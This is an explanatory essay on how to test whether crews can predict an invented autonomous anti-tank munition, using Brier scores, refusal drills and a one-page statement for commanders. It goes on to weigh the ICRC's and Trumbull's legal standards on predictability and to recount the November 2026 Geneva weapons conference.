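People can predict a machine's behaviour without understanding it. After 50 flights, a crew might learn that the munition usually breaks off its attack when tanks raise dust, without knowing why. They could then choose a better time to launch.

A system's behaviour can also be explainable without being predictable. In the earlier example, engineers could trace an attack on a tractor to its raised loading arm, which resembled a gun, without learning which other tractors the recogniser will mislabel. Patriot is an even clearer case because its criteria were written rules that an engineer could read, yet its behaviour surprised the people using it.

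Understanding why a weapon failed is most valuable in situations that have not been tested. A crew that knows the munition attacked a tractor because of its loading arm may also be wary of cranes and diggers, while a crew that doesn't know the cause will watch only for that model of tractor. But an explanation can be wrong or incomplete, and a convincing one may make a crew overconfident. Testers therefore need to check whether an explanation improves the crew's predictions, instead of asking whether the crew found it helpful.

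The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in its manual on operational testing. Testers must evaluate whether people can interpret a system's decisions, and how well users can predict its actions across the operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. The manual gives neither a scoring method nor a pass mark, so each test team has to devise its own.

### Testing whether crews can anticipate the weapon

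One way to measure this for the invented munition is to ask soldiers to forecast flights that have already taken place:

1. Testers choose 40 recorded flights that the soldiers haven't seen. The munition chose a permitted target on 20 and failed to do so on the other 20.
2. For each flight, the soldiers get only what they would have before a real launch, such as the map, the weather and reports of vehicles in the area.
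3. They write down the probability that the munition will choose a permitted target.
4. Testers compare each forecast with what happened.

The Brier score is a standard measure for the last step. Testers count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, subtract the forecast, square the difference and average the results, so perfect forecasts score 0.

| Soldier's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% before successes, 20% before failures | 0.04 |
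| 70% before successes, 40% before failures | 0.125 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 90% every time | 0.41 |

In a test where the munition fails on 20 of 40 flights, a soldier who always trusts it scores worse than one who admits to having no idea. In ordinary use, where the munition usually works, a constant 90% forecast of success would score much better, so testers should include many failures. They should also ask soldiers separately how often the munition errs on ordinary flights, because soldiers who have just seen so many failures may overestimate the rate.

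Testers could also count how many flights each soldier predicted correctly. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time. Several crews should take the test, since one talented soldier's score is little evidence of how well the rest of the army would do. If 10 soldiers forecast the same 40 flights, their forecasts do not count as 400 independent results.

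Soldiers may not learn when the weapon fails from experience alone. If a munition chooses wrongly in 2% of attacks, a soldier who watches 20 attacks in training has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes. Soldiers who see none will learn that the munition works, so trainers have to show recorded failures. The British inquiry similarly thought that Patriot crews needed more practice with false alarms.

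A second test checks whether crews notice that the munition is about to leave its envelope. Testers give each crew 30 realistic launch orders, 10 of which break a condition. The crews don't know how many do. Visibility might have fallen gradually from 8 kilometres to 4, or a new report might mention chimney smoke in a supposedly empty village.

| Crew | Bad orders refused (of 10) | Good orders refused (of 20) |
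|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 12 |

Crew B launches half of the flights it should stop. Crew C stops them all, but it also refuses most of the permitted launches, so giving it the weapon is of little use to the army. A commander who looked only at the bad orders would think C seemed the best.

The hypothetical munition has no radio link in flight, so after launch the crew can't notice a problem until the first attack has happened. Testers can show the crew film of the first four impacts, including one on a tractor, and see whether they stop launching. If the army built a version with a radio link, testers would also need to time the crew's reactions, because a soldier who takes 15 seconds to recognise a wrong target can't stop a dive that lasts 12 seconds.

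### A statement for the commander

Most commanders will never read a test report of several hundred pages. The Pentagon's manual calls for model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. A commander needs a similar document for the whole weapon, written in plain words on one page. The statement below is for version 7 of the invented munition. Each upper limit is the highest error rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

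| Item | What the commander should know |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Attacks on enemy tanks on open farmland, March to June, within the operating envelope |
| Tested conditions | 320 live attacks on many farms, in daylight, with at least 5 kilometres' visibility |
| Wrong targets, all settings | 2 in 320 attacks; upper limit 2% |
| Grass and young crops | 0 in 240; upper limit 1.2% |
| Bare or ploughed soil | 2 in 70; upper limit 9% |
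| Abandoned farmyards | 0 in 10; upper limit 26% |
| Civilian or friendly vehicles | 0 in 320; upper limit 0.9% |
| Known failures | Attacks inflatable tanks; in captive flights, sometimes labelled tractors with raised loading arms as tanks; may break off in dust; cannot recognise a surrender |
| Untested conditions | Combine harvesters; more than 20 other vehicles in the area; tanks with metal cages over their turrets |
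| Changes since testing | Software unchanged. New camera supplier: 60 captive passes showed no difference. Enemy crews have begun to fit turret cages |
| After launch | The crew cannot recall it |

The counts matter as much as the percentages. There were no errors in the 240 attacks on grass or the 10 in farmyards, but the farmyard result is weak evidence because it rests on so few attacks. A commander given only the overall error rate of 0.6% would not know this, or that both errors occurred on bare soil.

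The "untested" row can list only conditions somebody has thought of, so the page should make clear that any condition not listed as tested is also untested.

Secrecy is also a problem, because an enemy who captured the page would learn what confuses the munition. If an army sent the full version only to headquarters, crews would lose the information they need to refuse a bad launch. The army could instead keep the causes secret and give crews the practical limits, such as "do not launch where decoys are reported".

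Testers should also evaluate the statement, since the manual requires them to evaluate the instructions given to users. They could give the statement to 10 crews chosen at random, give another 10 only the overall error rate, and ask all 20 to forecast the results of the same flights. If the crews with the statement forecast no better than the others, it needs rewriting, even if all its numbers are correct.

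### A launch outside the tested mix

Suppose that the following April a brigade commander wants to launch 20 of these munitions, one after another, at tanks spread over farmland. The launch meets every condition of the operating envelope. It is daylight, the air is clear, no friendly armour is nearby and the farms are empty. But scouts believe that 60% of the tanks are parked in abandoned farmyards, a setting used in only 3% of the test attacks.

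The commander expects 15 attacks, about nine of them in farmyards. Using the overall rate of 0.6%, a staff officer calculates 0.1 wrong attacks and recommends launching. But the ten test attacks in farmyards cannot rule out an error rate of 26% there, which would mean about 2.3 wrong attacks in nine. Neither figure is a reliable forecast. The true rate in farmyards may be low, but the army has hardly any evidence that it is.

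The statement also gives reasons for concern. Tractors with loading arms are a known problem, and people park them in farmyards. Refugees may be sheltering in barns that looked empty to the scouts.

| Option | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Launch as planned | Very little for 60% of the tanks | Perhaps two or more wrong attacks |
| Exclude the farmyards | Good if the fields are mostly grass | Leaves most of the tanks untouched |
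| Confirm each farmyard tank, then search only a small circle around it | Accurate dives and short-range labels | Soldiers or scout drones must get close |
| Test in farmyards first | 149 clean attacks would support a 2% limit | Weeks of delay; the tanks may move |

A cautious commander would combine the second and third options. The munition could search the fields by itself, and the brigade would attack a tank in a farmyard only after somebody had identified it. The brigade would probably destroy fewer tanks on the first day. This approach may also work less well later, because enemy crews who notice that the fields are dangerous will move into the farmyards.

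The answer could change if the tanks in the farmyards were about to overrun the brigade. A commander might then accept more risk, but would still have to compare the munition with other weapons, such as artillery directed by someone who can see the target. Even then, the commander could no longer treat the 2% limit as if it covered the whole area.

### How much uncertainty the law allows

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. The law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this rule covers a weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, because using it would be like firing blind. The ICRC is most concerned about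 weapons that keep learning after activation and about swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways. It doubts that probabilities alone would let a commander anticipate the effects of such a swarm well enough.

The ICRC would ban some autonomous weapons. For the rest, it holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and period of use, including reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under tight limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. It would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

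The invented munition would meet some of these conditions. It attacks tanks, which are military objectives by nature, and it searches a limited area for half an hour with a recogniser that doesn't change. But nobody can supervise or recall it, and although its envelope excludes inhabited buildings, a civilian could still drive past. It would probably need a radio link and stricter control of the area to meet the rest.

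The exact wording of a ban would matter for such a munition. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* proposes banning weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The 2026 paper uses the same phrase in one place but has "or" instead of "and" in its summary. Read strictly, the version with "and" requires a weapon's effects to meet all three conditions, so it could ban a munition with well-measured error rates because nobody can explain its individual labels. The version with "or" could mean that only weapons failing all three are banned. The ICRC may not have intended any difference, but treaty drafters would have to choose between them and decide what "sufficiently" means.

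US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Trumbull reads this as a reason to let users adjust where, when and how the weapon operates. On this reading, a commander doesn't need to know which tank the weapon will hit if the limits on its use make the remaining uncertainty acceptable.

Trumbull also argues that the law has never required certainty. Circumstances can change while a long-range missile is in flight, and soldiers often act on incomplete or mistaken information. The law requires them to make reasonable, good-faith judgements from what they know or reasonably should know. Some uses of autonomous weapons would still fail this test. His example is a munition that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours, during which a tank might drive from an empty field into a city. That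 search, measured as area multiplied by time, is about 620 times as large as the invented munition's search in one flight.

The phrase "should know" makes the commander's statement legally important. If the page shows only ten test attacks in farmyards, a commander who launches there anyway can hardly call a wrong attack unforeseeable. If the testers left out that row, more of the responsibility would seem to be theirs. The British inquiry into the Tornado similarly found contributory factors well beyond the decision the crew had a minute to make, in the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of air routes.

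In the farmyard case, the two approaches lead to similar decisions. The ICRC would object because civilians might be present and nobody could intervene, while Trumbull's standard would make it hard to call the launch reasonable on so little evidence. They differ more over the open fields. With a measured error rate below about 1% and only an occasional civilian car, Trumbull's approach could allow the launch if the expected harm was proportionate, whereas the ICRC would limit such weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

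The ICRC's rule is easier to apply and gives civilians more protection if the test results turn out to be wrong. But by banning everything insufficiently predictable, it could rule out a munition that makes fewer mistakes than the available alternatives. Trumbull's standard allows that comparison, but it depends on commanders receiving honestly reported test results and having time to use them, and the Patriot crew had only about a minute.

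### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates particular types of weapon. Their expert group agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to lawful use, but did not say how much a person must be able to predict. Before the convention's review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that the conference was to consider what could form the basis of a new agreement.

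The UN arms conference ended a day late without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus among its 128 member states, so a few can block the rest. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. A campaign group, Stop Killer Robots, had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

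Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of how the text changed. At about 2:00 a.m. on the final morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and neither was in the draft by 3:30. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

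The outcome leaves open whether the new instrument will address unpredictable weapons. If the experts take up the subject, they will need a checkable requirement. They could ask for error rates in each setting where a force plans to use the weapon, or for evidence that ordinary crews can forecast its behaviour. A weapon might pass one of these tests and fail the other, as the Patriot example suggests, since the system surprised its crews even though its rules were readable.
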